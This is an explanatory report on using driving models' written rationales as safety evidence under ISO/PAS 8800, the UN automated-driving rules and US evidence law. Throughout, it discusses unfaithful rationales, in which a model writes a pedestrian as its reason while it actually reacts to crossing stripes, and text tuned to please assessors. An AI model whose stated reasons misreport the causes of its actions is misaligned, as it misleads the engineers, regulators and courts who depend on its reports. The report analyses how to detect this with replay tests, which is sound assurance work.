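ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems on series-production road vehicles. Unlike UL 4600, it also applies when a human supervises the system. ISO publishes only the introduction and contents list free of charge, so public knowledge of the clauses comes mostly from papers that quote or summarise them.

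ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a computer crash. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun.

The ISO/PAS 8800 safety lifecycle starts with an assurance argument and a set of safety requirements for the AI system, followed by data management and model development (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026)). Testing and safety analysis come next, and once the cars are on the road, the developer has to keep collecting field data and re-evaluating the argument. ISO explains in the introduction that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee low risk, so the specification concentrates on principles for an argument specific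 to each project.

The safety analysis is supposed to trace a chain of cause and effect. For the pedestrian in low sun, it might run like this:

low sun → too few backlit pedestrians in the training data → the model misses the pedestrian → the car keeps its speed → collision

In ISO/PAS 8800's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition. It exposes an insufficiency in the model, which leads to an error that spreads through the system. A rationale such as "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear" could help an engineer identify that error. But it would contain nothing about the sun or the training data, which the developer would have to address to prevent another collision.

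Explainability is one of the safety-related properties covered in Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). ISO labels this annex "informative", so it gives guidance rather than requirements. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 also lists heat maps and interpretable internal features, but under measures for safer training. No heading in the draft's table of contents mentions natural-language explanations.

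NVIDIA can offer Alpamayo's rationales for ISO/PAS 8800 arguments, but the specification doesn't seem to require them. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and the next edition might require them.

The older ISO 21448 allows more directly for evidence about reasons. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard recommends analysing whether machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and that developers can make the result a pass/fail criterion.

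*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The conversion would be even harder for rationales, because nobody can currently work out from a limit on pedestrian deaths how many unfaithful rationales to allow.

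*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for language models in vehicles around the hazard of delayed steering. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. Writing a rationale could make the delay worse. Alpamayo-R1 can't plan a path until it has finished its rationale, and a complicated scene may need a longer one. The developer can cap the length, but the model then has less room for its reasons. A safety case that uses rationales as evidence would also have to show that producing them doesn't dangerously delay steering.

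### An argument that the car slows for the right reason

Suppose a developer wants to claim that pedestrians themselves make its system slow down. This claim belongs in a safety case because a model might instead have learned to slow for the painted stripes of a crossing. Such a model would pass every test at marked crossings but fail to slow for someone crossing elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe.

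With invented numbers, the argument could look like this:

- Main claim: In the city's daytime traffic, the system slows for pedestrians for the right reason.
- Sub-claim A: The system slows when a pedestrian is in its path or about to enter it.
- Evidence for A: Scenario tests and recorded drives.
- Sub-claim B: The pedestrian is what makes it slow.
- Evidence for B: In 97% of 10,000 recorded slowdowns near pedestrians, the rationale gave a pedestrian as the reason.
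- Argument from this evidence to B: The model's rationales state what caused it to slow.

Sub-claim A doesn't need rationales, but sub-claim B depends entirely on the last line, which the developer has only asserted. The example argument in ISO's 2024 draft uses an "assurance claim point" to mark an assumption, inference or piece of evidence that needs its own justification. The last line would need one, and it faces at least four defeaters.

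| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The text is unfaithful. The model slows for the stripes but writes about the pedestrian. | Replays with the pedestrian removed, and others with the stripes removed |
| The test scenes are unlike the road. | Scenes sampled from the fleet's own drives, with separate results for children, crowds and unmarked crossings |
| The developer tuned the text to please assessors. | A list of every reward and filter that acted on the text, and replays of the model from before and after the tuning |
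| The model in the car isn't the one tested. | The same tests on the production model, repeated for each release |

For the first defeater, the developer would take a random sample of the slowdowns and run the same pedestrian-erasing replay that crash investigators could use. The model should no longer plan to slow when the pedestrian is erased, but should still plan to slow when only the stripes are erased. The sample has to exclude scenes with another good reason to slow, such as a red light, because the car would slow there with or without the pedestrian, and the test would wrongly suggest that the pedestrian played no part in the model's decision.

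These replays could make the argument much stronger, but they also make the rationales unnecessary, because a safety case that included both would get nearly all its support for sub-claim B from the replays. If the slowdown disappears in 980 of 1,000 replays, B has good support even without the rationales. If the slowdown usually remains, the 97% figure can't make up for that.

The second defeater applies to replays as much as to rationales. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 replayed scenes include a child, and the model passes all 60. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still be slowing for the wrong reason in up to 5% of encounters with children. The developer would need 3,000 such scenes to lower that limit to 0.1%, and the fleet may not have recorded that many.

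Assessors can cause the third problem themselves by asking for clearer rationales. If the share of slowdowns explained by a pedestrian rises from 90% to 97% while the replay results stay the same, the wording has improved but the model's reasons for slowing have not. Comparing the two versions would reveal this, but only if the developer kept the earlier one.

The fourth defeater matters in practice because NVIDIA expects carmakers to use student models, and a student may slow down for different reasons than its teacher does. ISO's 2024 draft has a heading for teacher-student training, so its drafters knew the topic was relevant to safety.

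### What safety researchers think of explanations as evidence

Researchers were debating explanations as safety evidence before driving models could write rationales. Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020) offered a template for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a given context. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), their approach starts by asking why the project needs interpretability. Under their template, interpretability is therefore something a developer has to demonstrate, rather than evidence that the system is safe.

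*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the University of York, distinguishes explanations of single decisions, which help after an accident, from explanations of a model's overall logic, which help developers predict when it will go wrong. A rationale explains a single decision. Many rationales together might reveal a pattern, but they don't establish that the model will follow it next time.

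Habli later co-wrote *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), which concludes that explanation methods are valuable in safety assurance but can't assure safety by themselves. The same seems true for driving. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) likewise argues for combining four categories of evidence rather than depending on one.

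The sceptics' main objection is that it is hard to show an explanation is correct. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that precise and correct explanations could give an authority confidence, but warns that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct "are still lacking". Researchers have since made some progress. Intervention tests can now show that a particular rationale is wrong about a driving model, but they cannot yet show that a rationale is complete.

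In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts familiar with AI certification and explanation methods, who had similar doubts. All considered transparency important. They found the methods useful for exposing biases and failures during development, but expected little from them in certification, which needs comprehensive and correct information. The group was small, came from the researchers' own contacts in German-speaking countries, and mostly discussed methods other than rationales. But the objection applies at least as strongly to driving rationales, which are usually designed to give only one or two causes.

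The most specific criticism comes from Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA. They derived 19 criteria for evidence from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and academic guidance, and asked whether each of six kinds of explanation could in principle meet each criterion, regardless of how well it was implemented. Alpamayo-type rationales fully met three criteria, partly met nine and failed seven. The best method, a structural causal model (a map of which variables affect which others), fully met 16 and failed none.

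Priyadershi and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association and intervention. A log of rationales can show that the model tends to write about pedestrians when it slows, which is an association. They interpret the standards as requiring evidence of what would happen if somebody changed the scene, which is an intervention. They therefore rate rationales as inadequate for identifying hazards and investigating incidents. For monitoring a car while it drives, they rate rationales and causal models equally, at four points out of six.

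This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's marketing claim that rationales let engineers audit exactly why the car made a decision. The scoring has weaknesses, though. Priyadershi and colleagues did it themselves, and they acknowledge that a looser reading of "causal" in the standards would produce criteria that favour no particular method. Their preferred method also performed poorly when they tried it. On the Alpamayo recordings from *Lost in Fog*, the causal model they fitted linked only three of the seven kinds of image disturbance to changes in the path. When they tried to diagnose the disturbance from the model's behaviour, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common one.

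A defender of rationales could also reply that engineers can combine the text with a test. If a rationale gives a pedestrian as the reason, an engineer can erase the pedestrian from the model's input and check whether its decision changes. The two steps together do provide evidence about causes, but nearly all of it comes from the erasure, since the text only helps the engineer choose what to erase.

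Koopman doesn't appear to have published a position on explanations as evidence, but he has written about what makes safety cases difficult for autonomous systems. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) asks who or what will cope when the car leaves the specific environment that its safety case assumes. A human driver can often recognise that something is odd and slow down. A rationale is unlikely to give a reliable warning, because the model that fails to recognise the unfamiliar situation also writes the rationale.

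### Which uses survive the defeaters?

Rationales don't work as direct evidence of safety. The first defeater rules them out unless intervention tests support them, and even then they add very little to the test results.

Rationales work much better as a debugging aid, because engineers can check each lead. If a rationale gives a shadow as the reason for braking, the engineers can replay the scene without the shadow. A false lead only loses them some time. If the replay confirms the lead, the hazard is real however they found it, and the replay goes into the safety case as the evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues also accept that evidence which fails their criteria can still be useful for screening.

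Rationales can also help engineers decide which scenes to replay. Take 1,000 slowdowns near pedestrians, in scenes with nothing else to slow for, and suppose the replays gave these invented results:

| What the rationale gave as the reason | Slowdowns | Still slows with the pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 900 | 18 |
| Something else | 100 | 40 |

The model slowed for the wrong reason 58 times in total. By replaying only the 100 slowdowns in the second row, an engineer would find 40 of the 58 with a tenth of the work. If the rationales were unrelated to the causes, the engineer would expect to find only about six. A developer could measure this advantage on a sample before relying on it. But the engineer would miss the 18 cases in the first row, and so would still have to replay some slowdowns whose rationales look fine.

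Rationales could also supply in-service indicators, though with more conditions. A developer could count how often cars slow near pedestrians without the rationale citing a pedestrian. If a fleet had 10,000 slowdowns near pedestrians a day and the normal rate was 3%, there would be about 300 of these cases a day, with random variation of about 17 either way, so a jump to 400 would be easy to detect. The cause might be a software fault, or it might be a street festival where the rationales cited other hazards instead, so the developer should replay a sample of the cases rather than ground the fleet.

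If the count stayed at 300, that wouldn't show the model was driving safely, because a model that always mentioned the pedestrian and always braked too late would also keep the count steady. The number of mismatches between the text and the planned path would be a better indicator, because each mismatch means that one of the two is wrong.

Priyadershi and colleagues' data suggest that an indicator based on rationales could miss many unusually large changes in a car's planned path. Of 19,461 runs in which disturbed images had moved Alpamayo's path unusually far, only 48.4% showed any change in the rationale. The researchers could also compare each disturbed run with a clean run of the same scene, which a car on the road can't do.

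The indicator would need regular checks, like the meta-SPIs of Ratiu and colleagues. Each month, the developer could replay a few hundred random slowdowns and check whether those whose rationale doesn't mention a pedestrian are still more likely to have the wrong cause. If that difference disappeared after an update, the developer would have to retire the indicator, even if its daily figures had improved.

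Finally, a developer could leave rationales out of the safety case. The case would still have scenario tests, road statistics and intervention tests, and the developer could make it less dependent on the driving model by adding a separate emergency-braking system. The case would lose an easy source of leads but none of its main support. A developer whose production model writes no text would have to build the case this way anyway.

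## What would approval authorities accept under the UN rules?

UL 4600 is voluntary, but in much of the world developers can't sell a car until a government authority has approved its type. The 2026 UN rules on approving automated driving seem to let manufacturers submit rationales. Published accounts of the rules include no requirement to provide them and no method for judging them. An authority would have to decide how much weight to give a rationale, and at almost every step it could ask for better evidence.

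### One vote, two regulations

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body behind most international vehicle rules, adopted two texts with largely the same technical content on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for the countries in a 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for the countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, each of which decides how to put it into national law. UN working papers now use both numbers, although the July notice to governments still has 185 in square brackets.

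Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, when the objection period in the United Nations notice ends. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in roughly a month.

The parties to the 1998 agreement established the GTR in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It doesn't bind any manufacturer by itself. Each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

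Under mutual recognition, one authority's mistake can spread to others. In January, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). If a granting authority gave too much weight to a driving model's fluent stated reasons, an authority elsewhere might have to accept the approval without employing anyone who could spot the error.

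The granting authority also has a lot to judge. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on company management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). A guidance document will help authorities interpret the rules without adding obligations, but WP.29 won't vote on it until March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)), so its details could still change.

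### Auditing the company

A manufacturer must pass an audit of its safety management system, the policies and procedures it uses to manage safety over the life of the ADS. The way a company handles its rationales might show whether it manages safety well, though a rationale from one drive can't. An auditor could ask who reads the rationales, what the company does when the text doesn't match the planned path, and which training rewards applied to the text.

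In October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that could cover the last of these. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would include data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. A list of every reward that acted on the rationales would fit under model development. However, the Dutch also present the system as a way to avoid AI test procedures for individual products and new approvals for model updates. An update could weaken the link between the rationales and the path without changing the driving. An audit of procedures would miss this unless the procedures required repeating the intervention tests on each new version.

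WP.29 advised in 2024 that AI software updates should not significantly modify a certified function without renewed certification (GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024)). An authority that had certified only the driving would still have no obvious reason to look at the model's rationales again after an update.

### Submitting a rationale in the safety case

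According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to show that they meet this benchmark, with no single approach presumed better. Manufacturers could therefore include a driving model's stated reasons in their evidence.

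A driving model's stated reasons would do little to show that its testing was broad enough. The European Commission proposed that authorities judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, and added that none of these is enough alone (GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer could use the stated reasons to sort its test drives, for example by searching for every drive in which the text mentions a cyclist. That search would miss any cyclists the text left out, so searching the video would be better.

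An approval authority could also test a claim based on rationales. Under another Commission proposal for the guidance, the authority's assessor can use the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's results. The scenarios can lie inside the system's permitted operating conditions, at their edge or beyond them. If the manufacturer claims that its car slows because of pedestrians rather than crossings, the assessor could put a dummy in the road far from any crossing, then send the car towards an empty crossing with fresh white stripes. A manufacturer with only rationales to support the claim would risk failing these tests. It could run the same tests first, which would give it better evidence than the rationales, or it could drop the claim.

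### Simulation, track and road

Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The simulation must meet credibility criteria, because a manufacturer could otherwise pass any test by making the virtual world too easy. The earlier EU Regulation 2022/1426, which takes a similar approach, sets five criteria for virtual tools: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

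These criteria apply to the tools, not to what a driving model writes while using them. But a replay with the pedestrian erased is a virtual test, so an authority could reasonably treat the image editor as one of the tools. The manufacturer would then need to show that the model reacts to an edited street as it would to an empty one. It could film 100 places with and without a dummy, then erase the dummy from the footage that includes it. Suppose the model keeps its speed in 97 of the empty scenes but only 88 of the edited ones. The editor is evidently leaving something behind that makes the model slow down, and replays made with it would understate the pedestrian's effect on the model.

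A simulator can also be credible for one purpose but not for another. Even if simulated stopping distances matched track measurements to within a few centimetres, this wouldn't show that a model writes the same rationales in the simulator as on the road. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Alpamayo's vision was weaker on simulated images. A manufacturer that wanted to submit rationales from a simulator would need to compare them separately with rationales from the road.

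Rationales from track tests are hard to repeat. The Commission's proposed guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, as a way to make measurements traceable, validated and reproducible, though laboratories wouldn't need accreditation. A speed reading can easily meet those criteria, but a single rationale can't, because a new random seed usually changes Alpamayo-R1's text. The laboratory could instead save the seeds and report that the text mentioned the dummy in, say, 184 of 200 runs. Another laboratory could reproduce that figure, but it would describe only what the model writes.

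Guidance that SAE proposed in May does require explanations for collisions during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and explain the collision. If the ADS had played a part, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the causes. The manufacturer's engineers would provide this explanation. They could attach the model's stated rationale, but if a retrained model wrote a more sensible rationale before the same manoeuvre, that wouldn't show that they had fixed anything.

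### Reporting a crash after approval

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences. The invented crash, in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian at 17 km/h, shows how such a report might use the model's rationale.

The crash must first qualify as reportable. OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents suppliers, point out that some reporting thresholds depend on whether the event data recorder triggers. It probably wouldn't here, because the impact and braking together would change the speed of a 2,000 kg car by only about 4.9 km/h within the recorder's time window, well under the threshold. The pedestrian's injury should still make the crash reportable. EU Regulation 2022/1426, for example, counts a collision as critical if anyone involved needs medical attention, even if the recorder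 didn't trigger.

The table gives the main things an authority would want to know. The headings are illustrative, not the UN template's own.

| Question | Answer for the invented crash | Best record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | Yes, until the car stopped | Status flags in the DSSAD |
| How serious was it? | One pedestrian injured, hit at 17 km/h | Speed data and medical reports |
| What did the car do? | Held 40 km/h, then braked hard for the last 0.8 seconds | Time series around the collision |
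| Was the pedestrian visible? | Yes, for at least 3 seconds | Camera images |
| What caused the collision? | Not yet known | The manufacturer's analysis |

The logged rationale was "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead". Copying it into the last row would make no sense, because the car didn't slow down for another 2.2 seconds. The manufacturer could write that the model generated an instruction to slow down while its planned path stayed at 40 km/h. If the logged path confirms this, the statement is accurate and useful, but it describes the failure without explaining it.

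A proper answer might be that the model often fails to slow for pedestrians who step out from the left on wide streets. To support that, the manufacturer could replay 400 similar scenes and report that the model failed to slow in 310 of them, compared with 6 of 400 scenes in which the pedestrian came from the right. It could then retrain the model and run the same scenes again. The model's stated reason would have helped the engineers decide to check the path planner first, and it could go in an appendix.

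The UN templates are still rough. In October, the UK listed missing rows, undefined units, two conflicting ways of describing where a vehicle was damaged, and a definition of "critical occurrence" that it considered logically inconsistent (GlobalAutoRegs). The Commission asked for longer templates, confidentiality rules for shared data, and a clear route from a report's findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. None of these summaries mentions a field for the system's stated reason. Such a field would be safer next to the planned path than under the heading for causes.

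Another proposed change to the guidance would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence after deployment, while accepting that some analyses may not lead to corrective action (GlobalAutoRegs). SAE suggested that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if it is frequent and severe enough. A single rationale doesn't show how often a problem occurs, but the manufacturer could search a fleet's rationales for other occasions when the text called for slowing and the path didn't include it.

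The Commission also wants indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt, and mismatches between text and path might qualify. It reported results for two simple indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues' best monitor flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths and left 73 of 91 safe ones alone, which on the same scale gives

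(7/9 + 73/91) / 2 ≈ 0.79

That is respectable, but nine unsafe paths is a very small sample, and they were plans in a simulation, not crashes. An authority choosing between the indicators today would have no reason to prefer the text-based one.

A carmaker that bought its driving system from a supplier might be unable to do the analysis. If the supplier withheld the model's weights, the carmaker couldn't run a replay, and the logged rationale might be the only explanation it could offer. The UK and its approval agency, the VCA, have begun to consider approving an ADS as a separate unit, which would let a supplier obtain the approval and sell the system to several carmakers. They list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties of this approach.

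### Do the rules mention AI or explanations?

The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, according to the law firm Shoosmiths (*UN Automated Driving Regulation*), so they don't favour software that can explain itself. The draft GTR contained a statement on the use of AI, and in December 2025 OICA and CLEPA asked the drafters to clarify it (GlobalAutoRegs). A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has a draft reference document that lists black-box behaviour among the risks and gives examples of how to manage each one, but the document does not grant approval (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

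Japan has raised the question most directly. In October, it told the working group that end-to-end systems give little insight into how they reach decisions, are hard to reproduce, and make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then considering amendments.

Japan then collected views from governments and industry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that Regulation 185 already works for end-to-end systems and that these systems shouldn't be a special case, but also that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. Japan now wants to explore explainability "as a foundation for root cause analysis and corrective actions". This could lead to an amendment to the regulation or a revision of the guidance.

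An explainability requirement is the most likely way for rationales to enter the UN rules, and its effect would depend largely on how the drafters define explainability. If a system only had to produce a readable reason for each manoeuvre, Alpamayo would pass, but so would ORION, whose text had no sensible effect on its driving. A better definition would require the manufacturer to show which inputs made the system act, by changing the scene and running the system again. Manufacturers could meet this requirement with or without rationales, so it would be technology-neutral. Rerunning the system would require the exact model, its inputs and its random seeds, which would also address Japan's concern about reproducibility.

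The drafters would also have to say how authorities should check compliance. Britain has already found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and a vague explainability requirement could easily become another. The group responsible for the second phase of the rules holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. A manufacturer or authority could also raise the question of rationales at a series of workshops on implementing the rules, which began in October.

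### The EU, Great Britain and China

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the recitals of Regulation 2022/1426, these systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also provide documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. A manufacturer could include a model's rationales in the documentation, but an authority would look to the tests and the safety analysis to judge the risk.

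The British government aims to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving these vehicles in order to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame. They are the closest British equivalent to the NTSB's crash investigators in this respect, and they could use a driving model's stated reasons as a lead.

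The Act makes it an offence in many circumstances to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information, so companies have a strong reason to be careful with rationales. Suppose a company tells an inspector that its car braked for a cyclist and quotes the rationale, when its own replays show that the car braked just as hard with the cyclist erased. The company would be using a genuine quotation to mislead the inspector. If it had never run the replays, its position would be less clear, so a company might choose not to run them. Inspectors could deal with that by asking for the replays.

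China told the UN working party in January that its coming national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. When a rule specifies the tests and required results in more detail, an authority needs to rely less on the manufacturer's argument, so a persuasive rationale can have less influence on the decision.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. The US supported the GTR and is now expected to consider how much of it to adopt. In January, NHTSA had asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. The law firm Sidley emphasises in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relies on a safety case instead of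 a single performance threshold. Fitting this into self-certification would take some work, because no authority would review the safety case before sale.

Recent US federal policy has mostly gone the other way. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the first half of the year as a period of regulatory relief, in which NHTSA asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer improve safety much but still cost manufacturers money.

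NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026, will take comments for a year, and plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The possible chapters include the safety case, validation methods, and data capture and reporting. NHTSA could use one of them to advise developers on how to test a model's rationale before relying on it.

As introduced, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require a safety case for vehicles with an ADS. That would bring the US closer to the UN approach, though the requirement would be weaker without an approval step. A manufacturer could base part of its safety case on the driving model's rationales and sell the cars, and NHTSA might examine that argument only after something had gone wrong.

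## Would a court admit a rationale as evidence?

A US court would probably let a jury see a logged rationale as a record of what the driving model wrote. Using it to prove why the car acted as it did would be much harder, and would normally require testimony from an expert who had tested that model. No court appears to have ruled on a driving model's rationale, so lawyers would have to argue from rules written for other kinds of evidence.

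Courts matter because neither the NTSB nor NHTSA compensates anyone. After a crash, the injured person, the maker and the insurers often dispute the same data again with their own experts, and they can't simply give the jury the NTSB's conclusions.

### What a jury can see of an NTSB investigation

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a damages suit over the matters the report covers. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* defines that report as the Board's own, which includes its finding of probable cause. The NTSB doesn't object to the use of its investigators' factual reports, which include group chairman reports like the one on operations at Tempe.

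Lawyers still have to be careful about which document they cite. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech., one side argued that it had relied only on factual findings, but the court struck the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It*. Lawyers can't freely substitute testimony from NTSB employees either, because those employees need the General Counsel's approval to testify (Code of Federal Regulations (2014)).

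This could cause a problem with rationales. If an investigator copied "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead" into a factual report, the jury could read it, but not a later conclusion by the Board that the sentence had no effect on the car's path. Someone would have to pay an expert to work that out again.

The same statute restricts access to voice and video recordings. A court can order a party to hand one over if a fair trial requires it, but must limit its use to the case. A text log is neither, so it doesn't seem to get this protection, even though lawyers might use it much as they would a pilot's words.

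### Is a machine's statement hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made out of court and offered as evidence that it is true. US courts generally exclude it, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But the federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so a driving model's rationale probably isn't hearsay.

The leading example is *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (Kozinski, 2015), in which a man arrested near the Mexican border insisted that he had never crossed it. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at the GPS coordinates that an agent had recorded. A federal appeals court held that the image, like a photograph, made no assertion. The tack did assert that the coordinates were at that spot, but it wasn't hearsay because a program had placed it. If a person had placed and labelled the tack, it would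 have been hearsay. Five other federal appeals courts had already held that machine statements aren't hearsay.

On this reasoning, the hearsay rule would not exclude the car's camera images, which are like the satellite image, or its rationale, which is like the automatic tack. The rule could exclude an engineer's written comment that the car had slowed for the pedestrian, because a person made that statement.

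However, a tack is much easier to check than a rationale. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. They couldn't replay a driving model's output this way unless the maker supplied the weights, the inputs and the random seeds.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He argues that nothing clearly stops an ordinary witness from repeating what a chatbot concluded about a crime, according to his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). His change wouldn't exclude all AI statements, because the hearsay rules have many exceptions.

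For rationales, the change could favour injured people. The rules don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the opposing side offers it. If courts treated the car's text as the maker's statement, an injured person could use it against the maker, but the maker couldn't use the same rule to introduce a rationale that helped its own case. The maker might instead rely on the hearsay exception for descriptions of an event made while it is happening, which fits a text written three seconds before impact fairly well.

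### Is the log genuine, and is the text accurate?

Whoever offers a rationale must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence that it is what they claim. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

A digital signature and a precise timestamp would probably be enough if the "result" is the log entry, but they wouldn't help if it is the reason stated in the entry. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines what would happen if the provision were dropped over the criticism that it confuses authentication with reliability. Rationales illustrate the problem, because a genuine one can still be unfaithful.

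The federal judiciary's evidence committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule would be awkward to apply to rationales because generative AI writes the genuine ones too. The parties would instead dispute whether the driving model wrote the text at the time claimed or someone generated it after the crash.

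### The test for expert evidence

The maker in the invented crash might call an expert to testify that the logged sentence shows the model planned to slow down, so the brakes must have failed. Rule 702 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Courts) would require the maker to convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have also asked whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is.

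The error rate has to match the claim. Here, the expert would need to know how often this model's text matches its path near pedestrians, not just how often it mentions people who are there. Results from another model wouldn't be enough, and a rate from ordinary driving might fail the last part of the test if the crash happened in an unusual scene.

An expert who testifies that the pedestrian caused the braking should first have removed the pedestrian from the model's input and rerun the model to see whether it still braked. An expert who had only read the model's stated reason in the log would be interpreting a sentence, which jurors can do themselves.

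A rationale could also enter the case indirectly, through an expert's opinion. Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it, although the jury usually can't see that material. Crash investigators don't yet use rationales, so an expert would struggle to show that relying on one is normal practice.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who use AI, but doesn't clearly cover AI output offered without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same reliability test to "machine-generated" evidence. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. It also reports that public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

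The commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. One witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which someone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (testimony published by U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage this, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that current law already allows it (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

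In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machines, requires advance notice and ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional cases, other proof such as convincing validation tests could be enough. The committee wanted technology experts to examine the draft in the autumn. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group of civil defence lawyers, mentions a symposium scheduled for October.

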